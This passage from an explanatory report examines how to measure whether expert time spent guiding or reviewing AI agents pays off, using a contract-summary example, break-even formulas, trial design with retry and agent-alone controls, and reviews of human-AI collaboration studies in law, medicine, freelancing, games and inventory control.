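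A firm that runs its own comparison may well meet the same problem. If its lawyers can choose which contracts go into the trial, they will probably leave out the 90-page ones they would hate to summarise by hand. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and experiments in which everyone gets a fixed set of tasks. An employer can assign tasks more easily than METR can, and should be able to do so before its staff get used to always working with the agent.

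### What is wrong with the plain average

$S/M$ can be misleading even when the records are perfect. The table shows $S/M$ per expert hour for the contract example, along with the extra expert time needed for each additional correct summary compared with the row above.

| Design | Correct summaries | Expert minutes | Correct summaries per expert hour | Expert minutes per further correct summary |
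|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 700 | 0 | undefined | |
| Escalation | 880 | 4,500 | 11.7 | 25 |
| Full review | 900 | 6,000 | 9.0 | 75 |
| Expert alone | 950 | 40,000 | 1.4 | 680 |

The average is highest for escalation and very low for lawyers who write every summary themselves, but it would be higher still if a lawyer did almost nothing. Suppose she corrects just one of the agent's 300 wrong summaries in ten minutes and then stops. The firm now has 701 correct summaries for ten expert minutes, or 4,206 per expert hour. By this measure, her ten minutes are about 360 times as productive as the escalation design, even though 299 summaries are still wrong.

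The score is so high because the calculation credits her with the 700 summaries that the agent got right before she arrived. Any design that uses very little expert time benefits in the same way, and it benefits more when the agent is better by itself. Halving the referrals under escalation, for example, lowers the number of correct summaries from 880 to 790 but raises the average from 11.7 to 21.1 per expert hour.

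### Counting only what the expert adds

The remedy is to subtract. For two designs, where the second uses more expert time than the first, added success per expert minute is

$$\frac{S_2 - S_1}{M_2 - M_1}$$

The inverse of this measure, expert minutes per additional success, is often easier to think about. Escalation produces 180 more correct summaries than the agent alone and takes 4,500 expert minutes, or 25 minutes each. Full review produces only 20 more than escalation and takes another 1,500 minutes, or 75 minutes each. Having the lawyers write everything produces 50 more than full review and takes another 34,000 minutes, or 680 minutes each.

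The number of expert minutes per additional success depends on the starting point, so the firm has to state it. Each additional success under escalation takes 37.5 expert minutes instead of 25 when the starting point is the agent with a retry, which uses no expert time and gets 760 tasks right.

*JarvisBench* (2026) tests assistants that pass questions between a user and an agent doing the work. It takes the agent's average score with the assistant, subtracts its score without, and divides by the number of times the assistant asked the user for a judgement. An "attention efficiency" of 0.34 means that each request raised the score by an average of 34% of the full scale. The figure can be negative, which is useful because people sometimes make the work worse. But it doesn't account for how long requests take, so asking a lawyer which of two drafts was signed counts the same as asking her to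 read a 90-page contract.

A firm should not maximise even added success per minute, because the first few rescues will often take the least expert time. The lawyer who fixed one summary and then stopped added one success in ten minutes, compared with 25 minutes per added success under escalation. A firm that looked for the best rate would therefore stop almost as soon as it had started. It needs to know how many expert minutes the next success will take and whether the success is worth that time.

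### When to stop adding expert time

Suppose the total harm to the firm from each wrong summary is equivalent to losing 60 expert minutes. The firm should then keep moving to designs that use more expert time as long as each additional success takes less than 60 more expert minutes. Escalation takes 25 minutes per additional success and full review takes 75, so the firm should stop at escalation.

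Adding up the totals gives the same answer. Each total consists of the expert minutes for the design plus 60 for every summary that is still wrong:

- Agent alone: 0 + 300 × 60 = 18,000 minutes
- Escalation: 4,500 + 120 × 60 = 11,700 minutes
- Full review: 6,000 + 100 × 60 = 12,000 minutes
- Expert alone: 40,000 + 50 × 60 = 43,000 minutes

Escalation takes the least time, but only by 300 minutes. If each wrong summary added 100 minutes instead of 60, full review would take 16,000 minutes and escalation 16,500.

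Going up the list one step at a time works here because each further success takes more expert minutes at every step. It can go wrong if the list includes a poor design. Suppose the list also had a design with 4,800 expert minutes and 882 correct summaries. Its two extra successes over escalation would take 150 minutes each. A firm that loses 100 minutes to each failure would stop at escalation and miss full review, which adds successes at 75 minutes each. Comparing the totals avoids this mistake.

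The figure of 25 minutes per added success is an average over 300 referred contracts. Suppose the agent would have got 45 of the 200 hardest ones right and 60 of the other 100, while the lawyers get 95% right in both groups. On the hardest 200, the lawyers add 145 successes in 3,000 minutes, or about 21 minutes each. On the other 100, they add 35 successes in 1,500 minutes, or about 43 minutes each. If avoiding a failure is worth 60 minutes of lawyer time, the firm should refer both groups. If it is worth 30, the firm should refer only the hardest 200, even though the 25-minute average makes referring all 300 look worthwhile. This is a good reason to record results by type of task.

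### The break-even value of a task

The same reasoning works in money, and for a single task. If a successful task is worth $V$, and design $i$ succeeds with probability $s_i$ and costs $c_i$ per task, then the expected net value is

$$E_i = s_i V - c_i$$

This is the form that Yi and colleagues use. Let design 2 be the more reliable and more expensive of two designs. It is the better choice when

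$$s_2 V - c_2 > s_1 V - c_1$$

Collecting the terms in $V$ gives $(s_2 - s_1)V > c_2 - c_1$. Since $s_2 > s_1$, both sides can be divided by the difference in success rates, so design 2 pays when $V$ is above the break-even value

$$V^* = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{s_2 - s_1}$$

If the more reliable design is also the cheaper one, there is nothing to calculate, and it wins at any value.

Suppose a lawyer's time costs $2 a minute and the agent's running costs are small enough to ignore. Escalation then costs $9 per contract and full review costs $12, so the break-even value between them is $3/0.02, or $150, which is the earlier 75 minutes at $2 each. The agent should work alone on contracts where a correct summary is worth less than $50. Escalation is best between $50 and $150, and full review between $150 and $1,360. Above that, the lawyers should write the summaries themselves. A firm can therefore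 sort its contracts by value and use a different design for each range, provided the success rates are about the same for low-value and high-value contracts. The rates may differ, since valuable contracts are often longer and more unusual.

The formula assigns zero value to a failed task, but a wrong summary that reaches a client can do harm. If each failure also causes a loss of $L$, the expected net value becomes $s_i V - (1 - s_i)L - c_i$, and the more reliable design has the higher expected net value when $V + L > V^*$. The 60 minutes in the stopping rule represent $V + L$, the value the firm misses out on plus the damage it suffers.

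Lijo instead starts with people who work unaided and asks when an AI tool saves enough time to justify its errors. The break-even defect cost is the time the tool saves per task divided by the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. Compared with lawyers working alone, full review saves 34 minutes per contract and lets through five more wrong summaries per hundred, so the break-even is 34/0.05, or 680 minutes, which is also the last value in the table. If a wrong summary takes less than 680 minutes to deal with, the firm should use the agent. Health economists compare treatments with the same kind of ratio, the extra cost divided by the extra benefit.

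Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct, and few wrong answers given to a client can be corrected that quickly.

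A break-even value can look more precise than it is, because its denominator is often a small difference between two success rates. If the 88% and 90% in the contract example came from separate samples of 1,000 contracts each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. At the upper end, each additional success from full review takes about 32 expert minutes. At the lower end, full review produces fewer correct summaries than escalation, so it would not be justified however many minutes each failure wasted. A firm that loses 60 minutes to each failure could not tell from such samples which of the two designs to choose, though it could be fairly confident that escalation is better than the agent alone.

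### Whose minutes they are

Adding up minutes treats an hour of a trainee's time and an hour of a partner's as the same thing. If the firm uses several kinds of staff, it can multiply each person's minutes by what that person costs, and add the agent's bill:

$$c = \sum_k w_k m_k + a$$

Here $m_k$ is the minutes that people of grade $k$ spend per task, $w_k$ is their cost per minute, and $a$ is the cost of running the agent. If a trainee at $1 a minute needs 20 minutes to handle a referred contract, a partner at $5 a minute needs eight, and they make equally few mistakes, the partner completes more contracts per minute but the trainee completes more per dollar.

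Running an agent used to cost little compared with an expert's time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) put the cost at $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on the model, compared with $24.79 for a human worker, before any human checking. If a lawyer's time costs $2 a minute, $2.39 buys about 72 seconds of it. But agents can now work for many hours on a single job, and the cost can be too large to ignore. The Center for AI Safety allowed $150 per project in its tests of Fable 5, which would buy 75 minutes of the same lawyer's time.

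Wages can also understate what an expert's time is worth. If a firm has only one lawyer who understands shipping contracts, each hour she spends on the agent's questions costs the firm the value of the other work she would have done. Suppose she is paid $2 a minute, but her time would otherwise earn the firm $5 a minute. An additional correct summary under escalation then costs $125 instead of $50. If a correct summary is worth $100, escalation looks profitable when her time is valued at her wage but actually loses the firm money. When experts have time to spare, the same calculation can favour involving them more, because using a salaried lawyer's idle time costs the firm almost nothing extra.

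The scarcity of experts varies by month and by firm, so it is better to keep the conversion into money separate from the measurement. Lijo therefore recommends reporting minutes and dollars in separate columns. If a firm publishes the minutes for each grade of staff, the number of successes and the agent's bill, readers whose experts are cheaper or much busier can apply their own prices to work out whether the same design would be worthwhile for them. They can't do this from a total in dollars alone.

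## Comparing expert and agent together with each alone

A figure for added successes per expert minute is reliable only if the comparison behind it is sound. An expert's contribution to a task is the difference between how the task turned out with her and how it would have turned out without her. For a single contract, the firm usually sees only one of these outcomes. Once a lawyer has told the agent which draft was signed, nobody can find out whether the agent would have picked the right one unaided. A trial addresses this problem by assigning contracts at random to different arrangements, called arms, and comparing the average results.

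### The arms of a fair trial

The firm cares most about the arm in which the expert and the agent work together as the firm intends to use them. The other arms are included to rule out other explanations for that arm's result.

The agent might have succeeded without the lawyer, which the firm can check by adding an agent-alone arm. If a lawyer reviews every draft, this takes little extra work, because the firm can save each draft before the lawyer opens it and grade it later. Saving drafts doesn't work if the lawyer helps midway, because the agent then never finishes one unaided.

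The lawyers might have done just as well without the agent. Testing this requires an expert-alone arm, which is the most expensive arm to run.

A gain can also come from the extra attempt itself. When a lawyer returns a summary with comments, the agent redoes it, and the second version may be better regardless of the comments. The retry control gives the agent another attempt without expert feedback. In the contract example, a retry raises the number of correct summaries from 700 to 760, so only 120 of the 180 successes that escalation adds are due to the lawyers. UpBench, the set of freelance jobs from Yi and colleagues, has no retry control.

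The retry control should have the same budget as the expert. Escalation costs $9 per contract and full review costs $12, and either amount will often pay for far more than one retry. The agent could make several attempts and choose the best, or a second AI system could review its work, as in the Center for AI Safety's tests of Fable 5. In the contract example, suppose the agent would not get past 760 even with $12 of computing per contract.

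Finally, the help may not require an expert. Suppose an office assistant with no legal training handled the 300 referred contracts and got 255 of them right. The firm would have 850 correct summaries instead of 880, so legal knowledge would account for 30 of the successes on those contracts, and the rest would require only an attentive person. Including a non-expert in the comparison matters more as AI makes non-experts better. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, language model support raised non-specialist physicians from 60% correct treatment decisions to 85%, about the level that junior specialists reached with the same support. Expert specialists showed no significant gain.

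A trial like this would need about 160 contracts per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 76% and 88% at the usual 5% significance level. The expert-alone arm would then take about 107 hours of lawyers' time. Detecting a difference between 88% and 90% would take about 3,800 contracts per arm, which few firms would pay for.

### Synergy and augmentation

Write $S_H$ for the success rate of the human alone, $S_A$ for the AI alone and $S_{HA}$ for the two together. There is synergy when the pair beats whichever party does better alone:

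$$S_{HA} > \max(S_H, S_A)$$

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes this from human augmentation, which requires only that $S_{HA} > S_H$. Augmentation is much easier to achieve. A weak chess player who copies most of a strong program's moves will play better than they would alone, but probably worse than the program.

None of the combinations in the contract example achieves either, because the lawyers get the most summaries right when they work alone. But full review takes far less of their time than working alone, so the firm may well prefer it. Synergy in the success rate doesn't account for the time or money spent, so a firm that wants to know whether it is wasting its experts' time needs tests that include both.

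### Two tests for added staff

The first test is whether experts and the agent together beat the agent alone at equal spending. If they don't, the firm could do at least as well by spending the experts' wages on computing. In the contract example, both combinations pass, with 880 and 900 correct summaries against the agent's 760.

It is also possible that the experts are doing all the useful work. Suppose the firm has a second pile of contracts that the agent hasn't touched. A lawyer writing summaries from scratch produces a correct one every 42 minutes (40,000/950). If time spent on the agent's work yields correct summaries no faster than that, the agent doesn't make the lawyers more productive. The firm could release the agent's summaries as they are and put the lawyers to work on the second pile.

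| Design | Correct summaries beyond the retry control | Expert minutes | Minutes per extra success | Correct summaries from scratch in the same time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalation | 120 | 4,500 | 37.5 | 106.9 |
| Full review | 140 | 6,000 | 42.9 | 142.5 |

Escalation passes, but full review narrowly fails. Full review would have passed easily if the firm had left out the retry control and compared it with the agent's first attempt, because the firm would then have counted 200 extra successes at 30 minutes each.

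A shortfall of 2.5 summaries is far too small for a trial of this size to detect, so it wouldn't be a good reason to abandon full review.

The test also assumes that the lawyers have other contracts to work on. If they don't, the firm should base its decision on the harm each wrong summary causes.

### What the experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons but used different measures, so the researchers converted each comparison to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

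On average, the pairs beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better party by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So there was augmentation without synergy. The results varied a great deal, and two things helped to explain the variation:

- **The type of task.** When people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs fell 0.27 short of the better party. When they created something, such as a text or an image, pairs came out 0.19 ahead. The second figure rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two is statistically significant.
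- **Who was better alone.** Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people. Where the AI outperformed people, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI.

Most of those AI systems were not generative, and in over 95% of cases they advised a person who made the final decision, whereas an agent completes the task itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 release covers 420 papers. Pairs scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Excluding outlying experiments reduces the second gap to 0.20.

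The intervals overlap and the experiments differ, so these results don't show that pairs have got worse since 2024. It is more impressive that the two analyses found the same pattern, since they share almost no studies. The newer analysis has weaknesses, though. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones. Only 54 of the 451 experiments that compared pairs with people alone can be used to measure synergy, because the rest did not report how the AI did by itself.

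### Physicians and language models

One medical trial shows how much the missing arm can matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A random half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

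The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which suggests that it had a lot to offer the physicians and they made poor use of it. Without the score for GPT-4 alone, a reader might have concluded that it had little to offer them.

That trial took place in late 2023, and physicians have done better in later ones. For *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that assessed a case, compared its assessment with the clinician's, and showed where the two agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% if they gave their own first, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from the clinicians' scores with the AI.

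*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 58 physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of training. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. But according to LUMS, the Pakistani university that led the research, physicians beat the AI in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and context that it seemed to have missed. Physicians and the model together could therefore have done better than either alone if someone could have identified those cases in advance.

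The AI-alone arms in these trials tend to be small. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times on each case, Everett and colleagues graded 30 of its answers, and in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* 25 of the 400 graded cases came from the model alone. With arms this small, the AI alone and the expert-AI pairs could differ by several points even when the trial finds no significant difference.

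Written cases also leave out much of a physician's job, such as interviewing the patient and noticing what is relevant. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without physicians, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts the model received. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested a model with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of the others, not a significant difference. The trial had no AI-alone arm, and including one seems infeasible.

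There is some direct evidence that experts catch errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, most of which they identified. That is a good reason to keep experts involved, but it doesn't show how often they also rejected correct output.

### Why pairs lose

An expert who reviews an agent's work can turn wrong answers into right ones, but she can also do the reverse. Let $a$ be the agent's success rate alone. Let $f$ be the rescue rate, the share of the agent's failures that succeed once she takes part, and let $b$ be the share of its successes that she spoils. Then

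$$S_{HA} = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

This is greater than $a$ only if $(1-a)f > ab$, or, when she spoils anything at all,

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the agent is right 70% of the time, a reviewer improves on the agent alone only if she is more than 2.3 times as likely to fix a given failure as to spoil a given success. At 90% accuracy the ratio must exceed 9, and at 99% it must exceed 99. As the agent improves, it leaves fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil, so a reviewer who clearly improved results with last year's agent may make them worse with this year's.

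Two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss illustrate this. Both come from one set of experiments, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The threshold was about 2.7 for both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that the results differed because people who knew birds could tell when the AI was wrong, while people judging hotel reviews could not. This seems a good explanation.

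People can lose the benefit of an AI's good answers by trusting their own judgment too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied what professional radiologists could see when they judged cases. Contextual information about the patient improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, even though the two overlapped. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports the same findings.

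The second mistake, counting shared evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose a lawyer puts the odds that a contract has expired at 4 to 1, and the agent gives the same odds. If both started from even odds and relied on separate evidence, she should multiply the two and conclude 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same ambiguous clause, the agent's answer adds no information and she should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and analyses when it turns a helpful AI into a harmful one.

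People also accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment, despite 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Over-trust, which means believing that an AI errs less often than it does, is one reason an expert's rescue rate can be low.

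*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to the AI's predictions, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy, and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing over sending them the same cases without it.

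The same principle applies to escalation in the contract example. The agent is right about only 105 of the 300 contracts it refers, so the threshold is 105/195, or 0.54. A lawyer's review would leave the firm better off even if the share of good drafts she spoiled were 1.8 times the share of bad drafts she rescued. If she instead reviewed the 700 contracts the agent releases, 85% of which it gets right, the threshold would be 5.7.

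### Poor trials or poor partners?

Defenders of human-AI teams can reply that most of these experiments tested bad teams. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 29 of the 50 physicians had used language models never or less than once a month, and none of the 50 were taught how to write a good prompt, whereas the researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations for its result, so poor prompting remains an untested explanation.

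Training probably helps, but the trained physicians in Pakistan still fell well short of the model. The reply's point about the division of labour is stronger. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the work. They call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

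MASAI, a large Swedish mammography trial, suggests how much a good division of work between radiologists and AI can achieve. Sánchez reports that the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their scans read with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading, so they found more than twice as many cancers per scan reading. The trial can't show synergy because it did not test AI reading scans alone, but the result would still be useful to a hospital short of radiologists.

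Synergy does occur when each side can do something the other can't. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 computer science students and recent graduates programming tasks that combined vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code with a lot of tedious implementation. Working alone, the participants solved 18.9% of the tasks and the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 0.7%. Together they solved 31.1%.

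This experiment also roughly controlled for retries. The agent solved 4.2% of tasks when it had ten attempts at each and a researcher restarted it after procedural failures. Ten attempts used about 5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), more than twice what the pairs used, so extra computing does not explain the gain. However, this comparison does not count the participants' time.

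The pairs also pass the second test. Participants alone spent about 53 minutes per task, or 283 minutes per success. Pairs spent about 47 minutes per task, or 173 minutes for each success beyond those the agent achieved in its ten attempts. These figures are rough because Luo and colleagues recorded every failed task as taking the full hour.

However, Luo and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents almost always failed, so the tasks were not a fair sample of programming work. This selection largely excluded cases where the AI is the stronger party, in which pairs usually do worse than the AI alone. They also used models from mid-2025 and acknowledge that better agents may solve some of the tasks unaided. A firm that changes its agent should therefore rerun the agent-alone and retry arms, which take no expert time apart from grading.

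## Experiments with people guiding agents

In most of the medical trials, an AI advised a physician. In other experiments, a person guided an agent as it worked on freelance jobs, simulated customer service, games or medical consultations. The guidance usually raised the success rate, but few of these experiments recorded how long it took, so it is much less clear when it was worth an expert's time.

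### One round of feedback on freelance jobs

The most direct evidence on paid work comes from UpBench. Yi and colleagues gave its 322 jobs to three agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. An experienced freelancer marked each result against the job's checklist and commented on every item. When an agent failed a job, it usually received the comments and tried once more.

| Agent | Completed alone | Completed after feedback | Rescue rate | Expert minutes per rescue, reviewing only failures | Expert minutes per rescue, reviewing every job |
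|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% | 86 | 174 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% | 111 | 161 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% | 105 | 143 |

The last two columns combine these results with VentureBeat's report that the freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each review. If the freelancer reviews only failed jobs, each rescue of a Claude Sonnet 4 job takes 20/0.233, or about 86 expert minutes. But a client doesn't know in advance which jobs have failed. If the freelancer reviews all of them, only 11.5% of the reviews lead to a rescue, and each rescue takes 20/0.115, or about 174 minutes. When all jobs are reviewed, the two weaker agents take less expert time per rescue, because the reviewer spends less time on work that was already good enough.

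At an assumed $40 an hour, 174 minutes cost $116. By the break-even formula, reviewing every job pays only when a completed job is worth more than $116. According to Upwork, 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, so feedback would lose money on the cheaper ones. For a $50 job, the client would do better to hire a freelancer. Upwork selected only jobs that freelancers had already completed successfully.

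These estimates could be too low because they leave out the time someone spends checking the second attempt. The published rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 retried about 159 jobs and rescued 37, so if each extra check took 20 minutes, a rescue would take about 260 minutes and cost $173. The estimates could also be too high, because about 35 failed jobs never got a second attempt. If the agent had retried those too and rescued the same share, the 174 minutes would have fallen to about 143.

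The lack of a retry control is a bigger problem. If half of the rescues would have happened on an unaided second attempt, the cost of each rescue due to feedback would double. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such control and did not measure how often two graders would agree.

Upwork presents the same results under the name Human+Agent Productivity Index. Rabinovich (2025), in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*, emphasises the largest relative gain, which was GPT-5's rise of 14 percentage points from a base of 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed a larger share of its failures, but its relative gain was only 29% because its base was twice as high. VentureBeat highlighted Claude Sonnet 4's rise from 64% to 93% in data science, but that category had 14 jobs, so the rise amounts to four jobs.

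Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer and a co-author of the UpBench paper, wrote that the results validate the company's thesis that "the future of work is humans and AI, working together". Upwork makes its money from a marketplace for human work, so it has an interest in that conclusion. He also told VentureBeat that agents keep improving as people give them more feedback. But the curve that Yi and colleagues fitted for Claude Sonnet 4 levels off at 57%, less than six points above its score after one round. They fitted three parameters to only three data points, so the 57% ceiling is unreliable.

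### Information the agent doesn't have

In HAS-Bench, the set of 397 tasks for agents that work with people, the agent can ask questions before it commits to an action, as well as receive feedback afterward. Wu and colleagues ran every task with five models, first with the agent alone and then with the agent and a simulated person as equal partners. In one airline task, a customer wanted the cheapest economy flights for the following day. The agent working alone rebooked the customer in business class without asking about the cabin. When it worked with the simulated person, it asked about the cabin and booked the right flights.

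The partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across the models and six kinds of task. GPT-4.1 gained the most, at 16.9 points, and its success rate on research tasks rose from 13.3% to 66.7%.

Part of this gain comes from the design of the tasks. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated people information that the agent could get only by asking, so an agent that couldn't ask was bound to struggle. This setup is a fair model of a customer with a booking, but it overstates the value of help when the agent already has all the relevant documents.

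GPT-4.1 simulated the people and judged the results, and the two agents that gained most were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini. Agents may perform better when the same model or a similar one plays the person, though Wu and colleagues also tested other models in the human role on a subset of tasks. The results still can't be converted into successes per expert minute, because no real person spent time guiding the agents.

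In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) recruited ten people with experience of the video game Minecraft to help an agent play it. On the hardest tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% of the time with help. The players spent an average of 79 seconds on each of these tasks reading the agent's questions and replying, or less than two minutes per additional success.

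Helping took so little time because the agent often lacked a fact that a player could supply in one sentence, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe or that the best way to find stone is to dig down. The 79 seconds also exclude the time players spent on call. A hard task took about 21 minutes, and if a player had to sit at the screen throughout, each additional success would take about 29 minutes of the player's time.

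Wang and colleagues also tested when the agent should ask for help. The agent counted consecutive failures at a sub-task and asked once the count passed a limit. With a limit of one, the players were busy for nearly 30% of the time it took to make a stone pickaxe. Raising the limit to three cut this to about 10%. With higher limits the success rate fell sharply, probably because the agent got into situations it could not escape. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with limits up to five. The right limit seems to depend on how much damage an agent can do while it is stuck.

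### Tasks chosen because agents fail them

Gains of 70 points are possible only on tasks the agent can hardly do alone. To make their test more demanding, Wang and colleagues removed the memory in which the original agent stored successful plans, and no longer told it exactly where to find resources. They argue that a written guide to the game could not replace a player, because it can't respond to the agent's situation. That is plausible, but they did not test a guide, which might have supplied many of the same facts without using anyone's time.

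Luo and colleagues selected tasks even more strictly for their programming experiment, in which pairs solved 31% of the tasks, participants alone 19% and the agent alone under 1%. They kept a type of task only if a standard coding agent solved at most 5% of its trial versions and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. They also added tedious programming work and a one-hour limit, which made the tasks hard for people without AI, so the baselines for both the agent alone and participants alone were low by design.

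The gain was 11 more successes in 90 attempts, mostly on the harder tasks. Participants with the agent solved 7 of 30 hard tasks instead of 2, and 13 of 30 easy ones instead of 11. The agent also guided participants, about half of whom said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that it proposed.

How much this helps a firm depends on how often it faces such problems. If they make up 2% of its work, a 12-point gain on them raises its overall success rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

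### Help that breaks working results

In UpBench, feedback could not turn a success into a failure, because the agents revised only work that had failed. A real reviewer doesn't always know which work has failed, and may send back work that was fine. In HAS-Bench, the simulated person took part in every task, so their involvement could also do harm. Across the 30 combinations of model and task type, the success rate rose in 17, stayed the same in nine and fell in four. GPT-4.1, which gained so much on research tasks, went from five successes to three on the 31 airline tasks.

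A net gain can also include many new failures. GPT-4.1-mini solved 42 of the 115 coding tasks alone and 51 in the partnership. Its rescue rate of 39.7% implies that in the partnership it solved 29 tasks it had failed alone and failed 20 it had solved alone.

Some of those changes are probably luck. Wu and colleagues ran each task once in each setting, and an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An agent that fails a task through bad luck will often succeed next time even without help, which inflates the rescue rate. Chance also makes the person seem to break more tasks than they do.

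Wu and colleagues then gave the simulated person a larger role, volunteering information at a fixed point in the task instead of waiting for the agent to ask. With GPT-4.1, 27 coding and research tasks that had failed in the equal partnership now succeeded, and 13 that had succeeded now failed. Nearly all of the net gain was in coding, which gained 19 successes and lost six, while research gained eight and lost seven. In the failures Wu and colleagues examined, the person had stepped in too early or had supplied redundant or distracting information.

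The way a person helps an agent also affects how well it does. Wu and colleagues varied the simulated person's interaction style while keeping the task, permissions and private information the same. GPT-4.1's success rate in coding differed by 21.8 points between the best and worst styles, more than the 13 points it gained from having a simulated person involved. If real experts vary as much, a trial with one or two of them could easily give the wrong impression of a design.

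### Who makes the final decision

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a decision a person should keep. In their game, 69 classroom participants ordered stock for a shop, trying to avoid both running out and paying to store unsold goods. Each played up to three games, with a different kind of support in each. The score was a normalised measure of profit.

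| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---:|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| A person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who could see the model's recommendation and reasoning before deciding for themselves beat both the model alone and people who had only the formula. This is synergy as Vaccaro and colleagues use the term, except that the "human alone" group still had the formula's help. The comparison is more reliable than most because Baek and colleagues ran the model 100 times on each game, which largely removes luck from its score.

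The players improved on the model by noticing things it missed. In one game, some shipments never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock in transit, so it recommended orders that were too small. The model sometimes followed the formula, while players realised the goods were lost and ordered more. In another game, players ordering blazers cut their orders in summer and raised them towards autumn.

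However, when the model placed the orders and people could only send it written guidance every four periods, they scored no better than the model alone. This arrangement is the closest to supervising an autonomous agent. Baek and colleagues note that a better model or more frequent guidance might close the gap. Until someone shows that either does, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert who adds value by making decisions will add as much by occasionally commenting on them. But making every decision takes more of the expert's time, which the scores don't account for.

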